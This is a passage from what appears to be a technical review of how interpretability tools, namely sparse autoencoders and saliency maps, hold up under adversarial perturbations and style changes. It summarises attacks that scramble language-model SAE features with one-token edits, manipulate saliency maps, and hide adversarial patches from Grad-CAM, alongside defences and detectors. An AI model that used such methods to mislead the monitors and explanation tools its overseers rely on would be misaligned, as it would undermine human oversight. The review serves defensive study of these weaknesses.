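The SAEs at layers 2, 5 and 8 preserve almost everything needed to classify clean and noisy images. The model still misclassifies attacked images, and Stevinson and colleagues conclude that the SAEs retain the changes that cause these errors.

That may be true, but the accuracy figures can't establish it, because accuracy would also be close to zero if the SAE rebuilt attacked activations as nonsense. The paper doesn't report how often the model gives the same wrong answer with the SAE as without it. If an attack changes "truck" to "banana", the dictionary has preserved the attack's effect when the model still answers "banana" with the SAE inserted, but has failed when the model answers "umbrella". Both answers count as wrong, so accuracy doesn't distinguish them. The appendix doesn't give reconstruction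 errors either.

At layer 11, inserting the SAE restores the correct answer for 11% of the attacked images, far more than guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that the SAE may filter out some of the adversarial change. This could help as a defence, but it makes the listed features a faulty explanation for those images, because they lead to the right class while the network itself gives the wrong one.

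They also plotted how many features each kind of image activates and how much the sets of active features overlap, using activation thresholds of 0.1 and 0.001. They offer the plots as a starting point for later work. Using two thresholds is a good idea because an attack that spreads over many weak features should raise the count at 0.001 much more than at 0.1.

### Attacking the SAE itself

In the experiments so far, the attacker tried to change the network's output, and the SAE features changed along with it. An attacker can also target the features directly. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with language models, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). For a text $x_1$ with features $z_1$, they look for an altered text $x_1'$ that solves

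$$\max_{x_1'} \; d_z(z_1, z_1') \quad \text{subject to} \quad d_x(x_1, x_1') \le \epsilon_x,$$

where $d_x$ counts the tokens that an editor would have to insert, delete or replace. In the targeted version, they minimise the distance to the features of an unrelated text $x_2$ instead. The distance between two sets of features comes from the overlap of their $k$ most active members,

$$d_z(z_i, z_j) = 1 - \frac{|I_k(z_i) \cap I_k(z_j)|}{k},$$

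with $k$ set to the number of features that $x_2$ activates.

The attacker could replace or add only one token, using gradients to shortlist candidates and then trying them out. Li, Srinivas and colleagues repeated the attack at every position in the text and averaged the results. They tested SAEs for two sizes of Gemma 2 and for Llama 3 8B on four sets of short texts, such as news headlines and film reviews.

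Changing one token reduced the overlap with the original text's features to roughly 20–30%. That is about as low as the overlap between the experiment's unrelated texts, which were chosen to overlap by less than 30% for most models. The targeted attack nearly doubled the overlap with the unrelated text. Attacks on single features switched off about 90% of the selected features. The attacks consistently failed to switch on the features with the lowest activations, probably because many of these never activate for any input.

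When another language model replaced one word with a synonym, the overlap also fell, to between 66% and 73% depending on the model and SAE. A list of active features is therefore somewhat unstable even without an attacker, though no synonym switched any of the selected individual features on or off. The overlap score counts barely active and strongly active features equally, so small changes near the threshold may explain part of the drop.

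Li, Srinivas and colleagues conclude that the SAE is at fault, because the attacks hardly alter the language model's own activations. They tested this with a linear probe that detects one general property of each text, such as whether a headline is about business. The attacks raised the probe's miss rate by at most 4.5 percentage points.

This shows that the activations still encode the property, but not that they stayed the same overall. A probe measures a single direction, and the activations could change considerably in others. Replacing the token also changes the text, and some of the new features may describe that change correctly. Measuring how far the activations moved, relative to the distance between those of unrelated texts, would show how much of the change in features came from the SAE.

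The method would work on images with few changes. The attacker would use PGD on the pixels to alter the SAE features while keeping the predicted class the same. The attack might well be easier, since the attacker could make small changes to about 150,000 values in an image, whereas the language attack could choose only one token. Sabour and colleagues' experiments also suggest this, because an attacker who can match another image's activations also matches its SAE features. The numbers from language models don't apply to images, though, because a replaced word is visible and can change the meaning of a short text, unlike an invisible change in the pixels.

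### Sketches and artworks

The closest evidence on stylised images comes from Olson and colleagues, who tested SAEs on sketches and artistic renditions, though not on photographs redrawn by style transfer. They trained SAEs on the final embeddings that DINOv2 (a vision encoder trained without labels), CLIP and a ResNet produced for ImageNet photographs. For each encoder, they then trained two linear classifiers on photographs, one using the raw embeddings and the other using the SAE features.

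| Encoder | Classifier's input | Photographs | Sketches | Artistic renditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Embedding | 83.2% | 62.2% | 75.2% |
| DINOv2 | SAE features | 83.8% | 63.4% | 66.3% |
| CLIP | Embedding | 79.7% | 53.5% | 57.5% |
| CLIP | SAE features | 81.9% | 53.8% | 55.8% |
| ResNet | Embedding | 80.1% | 28.8% | 27.3% |
| ResNet | SAE features | 78.3% | 25.4% | 23.2% |

Olson and colleagues' results are more mixed than their conclusion that SAE features improve generalisation to unfamiliar images. They also tested a second set of ordinary photographs and a set of unusually difficult ones. In the twelve comparisons on shifted images across the three encoders, the SAE features did better in five and worse in seven. On artistic renditions they did worse for every encoder, and for DINOv2 the loss was almost nine percentage points, even though accuracy on ordinary photographs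 rose slightly.

The sparsity penalty may be responsible for the differences. With $\lambda = 0$, classifiers trained on SAE features performed about as well as those trained on the raw embeddings. A dictionary that has to describe photographs with few features may drop information that matters only in paintings and cartoons. It is harder to say why sketches don't show the same loss for DINOv2 and CLIP. Sketches remove colour and most texture, whereas paintings and cartoons often replace them with different colours and textures, which might activate misleading features.

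As with Islam and colleagues' read-outs, lower accuracy doesn't prove that the information is gone. Training a new classifier on the SAE features of artworks would test this.

Individual features would allow a more direct test. In layer 36 of DINOv2, Olson and colleagues found 90 features that responded to several classes and exactly matched a whole WordNet category, such as whales or woodwind instruments. One could redraw photographs of whales in many styles and check whether the whale feature still responds. Copies redrawn in their original style would control for decoder artefacts. If the feature drops to zero while a classifier trained on the layer's raw activations still recognises the whales, the dictionary has failed to capture information that the network still represents.

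## Do saliency maps survive small perturbations and changes of style?

A gradient saliency map, unlike a sparse dictionary, has no component fitted to clean images. It can still change completely when the image hardly changes, and other kinds of saliency map can fail to show a change that determines the prediction.

### Four kinds of map

Let $s(x)$ be the score of the class being explained and $x_i$ the value of pixel $i$. The gradient map gives pixel $i$ the saliency $|\partial s/\partial x_i|$, which is how fast the class score changes with the pixel's value. Gradient times input multiplies the derivative by the pixel's value, $x_i\,\partial s/\partial x_i$. In a linear model without a bias, these products sum to the class score.

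Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference image $r$, often a black one, to the image $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - r_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}\big(r + t(x - r)\big)\,dt.$$

These values add up to $s(x) - s(r)$, so the method divides the difference in score between the image and the reference among the pixels.

Grad-CAM uses the activations $A^k_p$ of a convolutional layer, usually the last, where $k$ is the channel and $p$ is one of $Z$ positions. It weights each channel by its average gradient and keeps the positive part of the sum:

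$$\mathrm{CAM}_p = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_p\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_p \frac{\partial s}{\partial A^k_p}.$$

Software then enlarges this coarse map to the size of the image.

### The same prediction with a different map

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, attacked the map and left the prediction alone. With $e(x)$ for the map of image $x$, scaled so that its scores sum to 1, they look for

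$$\max_\delta\; D\big(e(x),\, e(x + \delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon,$$

under the condition that the predicted class stays the same. They defined the difference $D$ in three ways. One attack lowers the scores of the pixels that were most important at first, another moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and a third concentrates the map in a chosen region. With a limit of 8 grey levels per pixel, the third attack moved the map of a trailer truck to a cloud above it, and the network still answered "trailer truck".

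They tested gradient maps, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT on SqueezeNet, using 512 ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly. DeepLIFT compares a network's activations with those for a reference image. They computed the overlap between the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels before and after the change, and the rank correlation over the whole map. The first two attacks lowered both measures much further than random changes of the same size did. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three to change.

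Randomly moving every pixel in the image up or down by 8 grey levels also changed most of the map's top 1,000 pixels, leaving an overlap of less than 30% for all three methods. Unrelated maps of a 224 × 224 image would share about 2%, so the ranking was not lost completely. The overlap is a harsh measure because it counts a pixel as lost even if a neighbouring pixel replaces it. Ghorbani and colleagues found that random changes mostly preserved the map's overall shape, whereas the centre-of-mass attack visibly moved the map.

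To explain the effect, they approximate the change in the gradient as

$$\nabla s(x + \delta) - \nabla s(x) \approx H\delta,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Their simplest example is a single unit, $s(x) = q(w \cdot x)$ with a curved function $q$. The relative change in each pixel's gradient is then $(w \cdot \delta)\,q''/q'$, which can grow with the number of pixels. But this factor is the same for every pixel, so the scaled map that they use in their experiments would not change at all. A map can only shift from one place to another if the network combines at least two units or directions.

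A function of two pixels is enough to show such a shift:

$$s(x) = \max(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2).$$

At $x = (1.01, 1)$ the gradient is $(1, 0)$. At $(1, 1.01)$ it is $(0, 1)$, although the score is 1.01 in both cases and each pixel moved by only 0.01. Integrated Gradients with a black reference is just as unstable. It assigns the whole score to the first pixel in the first image and to the second pixel in the second, because the larger pixel stays larger along the entire line from black to the image.

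### Curvature

An attacker can even choose the new map in full. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, changed an image $x$ into $x'$ by minimising

$$\|e(x') - e_{\text{target}}\|^2 + \gamma\,\|f(x') - f(x)\|^2.$$

Each image was perturbed so that its saliency map would resemble the map of an unrelated photograph. For example, a picture of a dog received the map of a cat. The experiment tested six kinds of map on VGG-16, with 100 images for each. The resulting maps closely resembled their targets, no prediction changed, and the network's outputs typically moved by about 0.001. Results were similar on ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121.

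Their explanation is geometric. Images with the same class score form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If the surface bends sharply, an attacker can move a short way along it, keep the score, and arrive where the gradient points in another direction. For the gradient scaled to length 1, $n(x)$, they prove that

$$\|n(x) - n(x')\| \le \lambda_{\max}\, d(x, x') \le \beta\, C\, d(x, x').$$

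Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature of the surface nearby, $d$ is the length of the shortest path along the surface, and $C$ depends on the weights. The path can be much longer than the straight line between the two images, so a small perturbation does not guarantee a small bound. The number $\beta$ belongs to softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big).$$

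As $\beta$ grows, softplus approaches the ReLU and its kink becomes sharper. For an actual ReLU network the bound sets no limit.

Dombrowski and colleagues therefore compute the map with softplus at a $\beta$ of about 1 and leave the classifier unchanged. In the two-pixel example, this turns the gradient $(1, 0)$ into $(0.5025, 0.4975)$, and the perturbation only swaps these two nearly equal numbers. At $\beta = 100$, the perturbation would still change the gradient from $(0.73, 0.27)$ to $(0.27, 0.73)$. On manipulated photographs, smoothing recovered the original maps, and attacks aimed at the smoothed maps were much less effective. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image, was about as robust but took 10 to 50 times as many passes through the network.

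However, the steadier map describes a different function and is not the gradient of the classifier that made the prediction. With $\beta = 1$, the smoothed version of the example scores 1.70 at $(1.01, 1)$ instead of 1.01. One can still defend the smoothed map as a summary of how the network behaves around an image, which may be closer to what most users want to know.

### A patch that the map does not show

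When an attack changes every pixel a little, nobody knows which region a correct map should highlight. *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification* (Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash, 2018) avoids this problem by pasting a patch into a corner of the photograph. The attacker controls only the patch, so the patch must cause the wrong answer.

They optimised the patch's pixels to produce a randomly chosen class $t$ and to keep Grad-CAM's map for $t$ away from the patch. With $m$ marking the patch and $\widehat{\mathrm{CAM}}$ for the map scaled to sum to 1, the loss is

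$$\ell(\tilde x, t) + \lambda \sum_{p \in m} \widehat{\mathrm{CAM}}_p(\tilde x).$$

The patch covers 8.2% of the image, so a uniform map would have 8.2% of its saliency there. The experiment used 50,000 validation photographs for VGG19 and 5,000 for each of the other two networks.

| Network | Target class reached, ordinary patch | Target class reached, hidden patch | Share of map on patch, ordinary | Share of map on patch, hidden |
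|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 99.98% | 77.88% | 76.26% | 6.80% |
| ResNet-34 | 100% | 90.3% | 61.9% | 8.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 99.9% | 93.6% | 71.3% | 5.3% |

Failed attacks don't explain the result, although hiding the patch makes the attack less reliable and the averages for the map appear to include the failures. Even if the patch's share of the map were zero in every failed attack, its average share in successful attacks would be at most 9.1% in any of the three networks.

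The structure of two of these networks suggests how Grad-CAM fails to highlight the patch that caused the prediction. In ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, the class score is a weighted sum of the last layer's channels, averaged over positions. If the map comes from that layer, $\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_p$ is exactly what position $p$ contributes to the score, so the map describes the layer accurately. But units there receive input from far beyond their own position, so a patch in one corner can raise activations elsewhere. The mistake is then to treat a position in a deep layer as a region of the photograph. The patch may also change the prediction by lowering the scores of other classes, which a map for the target class cannot show.

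An occlusion map is harder to manipulate. It is made by sliding a black square over the image and recording how far the class score falls at each position. Subramanya and colleagues tested patches optimised against Grad-CAM on a VGG-based network trained with object masks to improve its Grad-CAM maps. The patch's share of the occlusion map fell from 80.4% to 31.6%, which is still almost four times its share of the image area. Covering the patch removes the cause of the prediction, so the class score tends to fall. However, these patches were not optimised against occlusion, and ones that were might be harder to detect.

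They also ran ordinary PGD over the whole image, with a limit of 8 grey levels. This time they computed Grad-CAM for the original class and checked whether a box around its high values matched the object. The error rate was 66.7% on clean photographs and 67.7% on attacked ones. When the attack also targeted the map, the error rate rose to 76.0%. Grad-CAM's map for the original class can therefore stay roughly in place even when the network no longer predicts that class. However, the box already failed to match the object in two thirds of clean photographs, which limited how much the error rate could rise.

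### A shift that the network cancels out

Some saliency maps change even when the gradient and the prediction stay the same. For example, a linear model with weights $w = (2, -1)$ and bias $b = 0$ outputs 1 for $x = (1, 1)$, and gradient times input gives $(2, -1)$. Lowering the first pixel by 1, so that $x = (0, 1)$, and raising the bias to 2 keeps the output at $0 - 1 + 2 = 1$ and the gradient at $(2, -1)$. But gradient times input now gives $(0, -1)$, so the map assigns no importance to the first pixel.

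Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, use the general form of this example. They add a constant image $m$ to every input and change each first-layer bias to

$$b_2 = b_1 - w \cdot m,$$

which gives two networks with the same weights and the same answers. One of their networks read handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, and the other read the same digits with values from −1 to 0. Plain gradient maps were identical. Gradient times input changed, as did Integrated Gradients with an all-zero reference. By choosing $m$ pixel by pixel, within 0.3 of zero, they made a hand-drawn cat appear in the maps for a digit.

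The trick requires a matching change to the network's biases. An attacker who can only edit the image can't make that change, and stylisation doesn't make it either, so the result doesn't show that saliency maps break under perturbations.

The maps that changed can also be reasonably defended, because gradient times input measures each pixel's contribution relative to the value 0, and the shift changes what 0 means. In the digit example, 0 stands for black in one network and white in the other. If the reference $r$ moves from $(0, 0)$ to $(-1, 0)$ along with the image $x$, the difference $x - r$ is $(1, 1)$ both times and the attribution stays at $(2, -1)$. The same holds for Integrated Gradients in any network, since the second network's gradient at each shifted point equals the first network's gradient at the original point.

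Kindermans and colleagues found that a black reference gave stable maps under the uniform shift but not when they added a checkerboard. They had set the reference to the lowest pixel value everywhere, but the equivalent of the original black image would have been the checkerboard itself. They accept that the choice of reference matters and that normalising the data would have cancelled this shift. These points don't resolve their concern that users often don't know what a given reference implies.

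If black is coded as 0, gradient times input gives every black pixel a score of zero, whatever its gradient. Integrated Gradients with a black reference does the same. If style transfer turns a white cat black, the cat therefore disappears from both maps, although the network may depend on it as much as before.

### When is a changed map wrong?

Ghorbani and colleagues point out that when a gradient map changes under attack, it is still working correctly. It measures the network's sensitivity at the input image, and that sensitivity differs between the two images. Both maps in the two-pixel example are correct, but neither shows that the network recognised the truck by certain pixels and not by others, which is the conclusion people usually draw from such a map.

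The network may also have reached the same answer in a different way, as in Agarwal and colleagues' toy example. Ghorbani and colleagues did not measure how much the hidden representation changed, so we can't tell from their results which of the new maps reflect a change in the computation.

Even on clean photographs, a function's gradient depends partly on its values on images that never occur. Suppose two pixels always have the same value in real photographs. The functions $s(x) = x_1$ and $s(x) = x_2$ then agree on every photograph, but their gradients are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves more generally that if the data lie on a smooth surface within the space of all images, the derivatives perpendicular to that surface can take any values without changing the function on the data. Someone could therefore train a classifier to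 give nearly the same answers as another classifier but very different saliency maps.

This weakness is partly an advantage for adversarial images. A perturbation can move an image off the surface of natural photographs, and the part of the gradient perpendicular to that surface shows how the network's output changes under such a move. A gradient map may therefore be a good guide to which pixels an attacker would change next, even if it poorly explains why the network classified a photograph as a truck.

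### What deletion tests can settle

Researchers often check a saliency map by deleting pixels, which directly tests their effect on the model's output. They replace the highest-scoring pixels with a fixed colour and measure how far the class score falls. Some also run a version that deletes the lowest-scoring pixels first, which should lower the score only slightly. *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (2025), a reproduction study, uses both versions, including under a PGD attack.

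The result of a deletion test depends on the replacement value, so the test can't show which reference is right. In the linear example, setting the first pixel to 0 lowers the original model's output from 1 to −1, a drop of 2. In the shifted model the first pixel is already 0, so deleting it changes nothing. These drops of 2 and 0 equal the two attributions, so both maps would pass the test as faithful, although they differ for the same network function.

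Deleting pixels one at a time also misses shared evidence. For $\max(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1.01, 1)$, deleting the first pixel lowers the score by only 0.01 and deleting the second has no effect, but deleting both lowers it by 1.01. The gradient map ranks the two pixels correctly, but its scores of 1 and 0 greatly exaggerate the difference between their individual effects.

Deletion also leaves grey holes in the photograph, with edges and shapes that ordinary training images lack. The score may fall because of these artefacts instead of the missing evidence. Two controls are to delete random regions of similar size and shape, and to repeat the test with several fill colours or with blur. If one map beats another in all of these tests, it is probably the better guide to what the network uses. Retraining the network on images with holes would avoid this problem, but the test would then be of a different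 network.

Deletion tests are also harder to interpret on attacked images. An adversarial perturbation combines the effects of many small pixel changes, so deleting a random half of the pixels removes about half of its direct effect. The score for the class the attack produced, such as "banana", may therefore fall sharply whichever pixels the saliency map selects.

When the clean photograph is available, restoring pixels is a better test than deleting them. The test copies clean values back into the attacked image, starting with the pixels that the map ranks highest, and records when the prediction returns to "truck". Every intermediate image stays within $\epsilon$ of the original photograph, so there are no grey holes. Integrated Gradients with the clean photograph as its reference is closely related, since its values add up to the change in score that the attack caused. For Subramanya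 and colleagues' hidden patch, this map would be zero everywhere outside the patch, because the attack changes no pixels there. A user who receives only the attacked image can't run either check.

### Vision transformers

Most of these experiments used convolutional networks. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 kinds of saliency map on one convolutional network and seven transformers or hybrids. Stability was measured with Max-Sensitivity, the largest change in the map over small changes to the image, so a lower value means a more stable map. Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, scored 0.19 on the convolutional network and 17.18 on the transformer ViT-B/16. VarGrad, the variance of the gradient over noisy copies of an image, reached 73.5 on Swin-B, another transformer.

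Comparisons between methods may partly reflect the scale of their scores, so the rise for a single method is more informative. But the benchmark includes only one convolutional network, so we can't attribute the difference to transformers in general. Where Grad-CAM reads the network may also matter. ViT-B/16 computes its class scores from one additional vector, the class token, so the gradient of those scores with respect to the last block's outputs for the image patches is exactly zero. A CAM method has to read the patches at an earlier point, and the choice of point can affect the map.

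Attention Rollout was far steadier, with a score of 0.090. It multiplies the attention matrices $A_L$ of successive layers,

$$R_L = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_L + I)\,R_{L-1},$$

and reads off how much each patch feeds into the class token. No class appears in this formula, so the map for "truck" and the map for "banana" are identical. That helps stability and makes the map nearly useless for explaining why an attack changed one into the other. Nishankar and colleagues also found that it located objects poorly. A blank map would be perfectly stable.

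Their results on faithfulness are inconclusive. They measured it as the correlation between the scores of deleted pixels and the resulting drop in the output, which was near zero for most methods. Either the maps are all poor or the test is too noisy to rank them. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) argues that localisation, faithfulness and consistency under transformation each need their own measurement. Its own case study, on brain scans, shows example maps for transformed images but does not quantify their consistency.

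Smoothing may help transformers less, because many of them already use GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) studies ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 and confirms the link between curvature and unstable gradient maps. It also proves that how much attention maps can change depends on entropy, a measure of how evenly a layer spreads its attention. A layer that can put nearly all its weight on one patch can also move that weight to another.

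Gradient maps and attention maps can respond to training in opposite ways. In the theory of Mehrpanah and colleagues, a larger learning rate makes gradient maps more stable by reducing curvature, but makes attention maps more vulnerable to perturbation by letting attention become more concentrated. In their experiments, improvements in the stability of gradient maps often did not carry over to attention maps. The theorem on attention covers every pattern the layer could produce and perturbations of any size, so it describes how far attention could move, not how far an invisible change would move it.

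*eXIAA* (2025) reports that robustness in a network's predictions did not seem to extend to the explanations. It perturbs ImageNet photographs using images from the class the network ranks second, and compares the effect on gradient maps, Integrated Gradients and a SHAP variant of DeepLIFT with that of Gaussian noise.

### Stylised images

There is little evidence on whether saliency maps survive changes of style. A direct test would compute maps for a photograph and its stylised copy in the same network, then compare both maps with the object's outline. None of the attack studies and benchmarks above does this, although Stylized-ImageNet could supply the images. Geirhos and colleagues mostly preserved the overall shape when they made it, so the object boxes drawn for the original photographs should still fit.

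The closest evidence compares saliency maps from two networks, rather than maps for two versions of an image. *Learning Visual Representations for Transfer Learning by Suppressing Texture* (2020) trained a network on pictures whose texture had been smoothed away by a filter. Its saliency maps covered more of the object than those of a standard ImageNet network, which highlighted small regions. The same was true on sketches. This comparison, which rests on example pictures, suggests that a network's reliance on texture affects its maps, but it doesn't show how restyling a photograph changes them. *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports more compact and stable explanations on unfamiliar images, but it addresses shifts in general more than style.

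Even a careful test may not show whether a network used shape or texture, however stable its saliency maps are. In a cue-conflict image of a cat with elephant skin, the cat's shape and the elephant's texture occupy the same pixels, so maps for "cat" and "elephant" could highlight the same region. Checking whether a map follows edges doesn't solve this, because Kim, Lee and colleagues found that these images don't fully separate the two cues. Networks' responses to the shape cue tracked their responses to edges more than to whole silhouettes, and the transferred texture also carried some shape information.

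Changing shape and texture separately, as Burgert and colleagues did, is more informative here than a saliency map. For an ordinary stylised photograph, a saliency map can still show whether the network's sensitivity has moved from the object to the repainted background. This comparison also needs a copy of the photograph redrawn in its original style, because the decoder's artefacts may themselves produce large gradients.

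## What makes explanations hold up better, and how can a failure be noticed?

Many of the failures described so far arise because a network's hidden representations can change a great deal when the image hardly changes. One remedy is to train the network so that this happens less. The other is to keep the network as it is and look for signs that an explanation no longer applies.

### Training against the worst case

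Adversarial training changes the training objective. Instead of minimising the loss on each image $x$, it minimises the highest loss that an attacker can produce within a fixed distance of $x$:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} J\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The inner maximisation is an attack, usually a few steps of PGD. The outer minimisation is ordinary training, but on the attacked copies.

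In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-50s in this way on ImageNet and on Restricted ImageNet, a simpler version that groups similar animals into nine classes. They used $\epsilon = 3$, for pixel values between 0 and 1. A change of that length, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, shifts each value by about two grey levels.

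| Network and data | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, Restricted ImageNet | 98.0% | 4.7% |
| Adversarially trained, Restricted ImageNet | 92.4% | 81.9% |
| Standard, ImageNet | 76.1% | 0.1% |
| Adversarially trained, ImageNet | 57.9% | 35.2% |

They then repeated the search that Sabour and colleagues had used as an attack, changing one image until its representation in the penultimate layer matched that of a target image, but they set practically no limit on the change to the pixels. The result still looked much like the starting image with the standard network, but came to look like the target with the adversarially trained network, even when the search started from noise. The search used plain gradient descent, without a trained decoder or a penalty for unnatural images, so neither of those can explain the resemblance.

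When they did limit the change, the adversarially trained network's representation came close to the target's only if the limit was much larger than the $\epsilon$ used in training. An invisible change can therefore no longer give an image of a car the representation of a dog, which was the worst case for any tool that reads this layer. Feather and colleagues' tests with metamers showed that representation and appearance still match only approximately.

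Single units also became easier to interpret. Engstrom and colleagues raised one unit's activation by gradient ascent, again without any penalty, and obtained recognisable patterns such as stripes or red limbs. Different starting images led to the same pattern for the same unit. The patterns also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most, which is a simple check on the unit's meaning, though they illustrate it with only two randomly chosen units. Consistent with this, Dong and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks kept more of their unit labels under attack, and Gorton and Lewis found that SAEs rebuilt these networks' activations with less error.

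### Why this stability may not extend to other changes

The training objective limits the loss within a distance $\epsilon$ of the training images, but not further away. Stylisation moves images much further than $\epsilon$. If it typically changed each pixel value by 0.2 (a guess, for illustration), the image would move a distance of about 78, or 26 times $\epsilon$.

A unit can also be stable within the limit and still depend on texture. Suppose it responds to a zebra's stripes. Black and white stripes differ by perhaps 0.8 in pixel value, so changes of 0.008 hardly affect them, and adversarial training is unlikely to remove the unit. If someone had labelled it "zebra", the label would still hold under PGD but would fail when style transfer replaced the stripes.

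Engstrom and colleagues argue that the benefits extend far beyond the training limit and to unfamiliar images. Their evidence is that inversion also worked for photographs of classes absent from the training data and for structured random patterns. This shows that the layer keeps visible properties of such images, but testing whether a label assigned on photographs remains correct for unfamiliar images would require annotating those images.

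Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) give some support to the opposite view in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*. They use "adversarial" to mean two common corruptions, Gaussian blur and Gaussian noise. Their training doesn't search for worst-case perturbations, so the results are relevant to training with altered images in general, but not directly to the min-max objective.

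In one experiment, separate copies of a ViT-B/16 already trained on ImageNet were fine-tuned on 10,000 images each, at three strengths of blur and three of noise. On 1,000 new blurred images, accuracy was 64.9% before fine-tuning and 72.5%, 74.4% and 75.3% after fine-tuning on increasingly strong blur. The standard error is about 1.4 points, so the difference between the last two results could be chance. Fine-tuning on noise also improved accuracy on noisy images. But fine-tuning on blur made almost no difference on noisy images, nor did fine-tuning on noise on blurred ones, and accuracy on clean images hardly changed.

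To see where in the network the improvement arises, they applied the final classifier to the class token after each layer and recorded the first layer at which the correct class scored highest. After fine-tuning, that layer came earlier for corrupted images, more clearly with blur than with noise.

Gao and colleagues also trained SAEs on the output of the penultimate transformer layer, separately for the original and fine-tuned networks. For each image patch, they computed the cosine similarity between its SAE features in the clean image and in the blurred copy. The distribution of these similarities was nearly the same for the original network and the one fine-tuned on the strongest blur. They suggest that the gain in robustness may not depend on fundamental changes in the representation.

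This result has other possible interpretations. The SAEs were trained on clean and corrupted images together, so they could learn features for blurred patches. The result therefore can't show how well a dictionary fitted only to clean images would handle blur. Two networks can also have the same degree of similarity between clean and blurred patch features, even if one network's features differ from the other's. The comparison also covers only patches, not the class token, where the correct class appeared in an earlier layer after fine-tuning. The token could have changed while the patches stayed much the same.

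It is therefore safest to assume that training protects unit labels and concept vectors only against the kind of change used in training. A direct test, which neither study ran, would be to label the units of an adversarially trained network on clean photographs and check whether the labels still hold on stylised ones, with a standard network for comparison.

### Detecting attacks from sparse features

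Retraining takes a lot of computation and can lower accuracy on clean images, as it did in Engstrom and colleagues' networks. A detector leaves the network unchanged and flags inputs when the network's activations look unusual.

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) proposes such a detector, called SAEgis, for vision-language models, which take an image and answer in text. The attacks alter an image so that the model describes something else. The experiments used Qwen2.5-VL-3B and SAEs that had 32,768 features and were trained on ordinary data.

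SAEgis first looks for features that respond more to attacked images than to clean ones. If $a_{i,t}(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$ at image patch $t$, and $n_i(x)$ is the number of patches where it is active, the feature's score for the image is

$$\mathrm{score}_i(x) = \max_t a_{i,t}(x)\cdot \log\big(1+n_i(x)\big).$$

The method averages this score over attacked images and over clean images, takes the difference, and keeps the 256 features with the largest differences. For a new image, it counts how many of these features are active per patch on average. If the count is higher than for 98% of a separate set of clean images, SAEgis flags the image as attacked.

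The tests covered three attacks, SSA-CWA, M-Attack and FOA-Attack, on two sets of everyday images and one set of medical images. Each test set had 100 clean and 100 attacked images. The table shows the percentage of M-Attack images that SAEgis detected when its features were chosen using examples from each attack. The single-layer version uses a layer between the vision encoder and the language model, and the three-layer version adds two encoder layers.

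| Images | One layer, examples from M-Attack | One layer, examples from SSA-CWA | Three layers, examples from SSA-CWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS17 (everyday) | 95% | 35% | 99% |
| LLaVA (everyday) | 86% | 58% | 99% |
| Medical | 79% | 30% | 90% |

A single-layer detector that seemed reliable missed most M-Attack images in two of the three sets when its features came from another attack. Combining three layers solved the problem here. However, the layers were chosen using preliminary tests with FOA-Attack, so the similarly good results on that attack don't fully test the detector on an unseen attack. A simpler detector without sparse features did about as well by comparing raw activations from the same three layers with average clean and attacked activations.

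Sparse features had a clearer advantage when the type of image changed, but false alarms also rose. The threshold should flag about 2% of clean images. The published precision and recall imply that the single-layer version flagged 41 of 100 clean medical images when its features and threshold came from everyday images and SSA-CWA. The three-layer version flagged 13. In the opposite direction, with features from medical images and FOA-Attack, it flagged 22 of 100 clean everyday images. Like the explanation tools it might protect, the detector has parts fitted to clean images, and a stylised photograph could probably set it off without any attack.

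The SAE's reconstruction error was also tested as a warning sign, but it was almost the same for clean and attacked images. In this model, the SAE seems to reconstruct attacked activations about as well as clean ones, at least on average over the layer. This is some evidence against the idea that attacks simply produce activations outside the dictionary's range. It also means that checking reconstruction error alone would have missed the attacks.

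### Detecting attacks from concept patterns

*DNN-GP* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) learns concepts from the images rather than from the classifier's hidden layers. It trains an autoencoder on the original dataset that must describe each image using a fixed codebook of 512 vectors, called concepts. For the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the encoder produces an 8 × 8 grid, and DNN-GP records the nearest concept and its distance at each position. A one-class support vector machine (SVM), which learns a boundary around normal examples, then classifies the pattern of concepts and distances as normal or abnormal.

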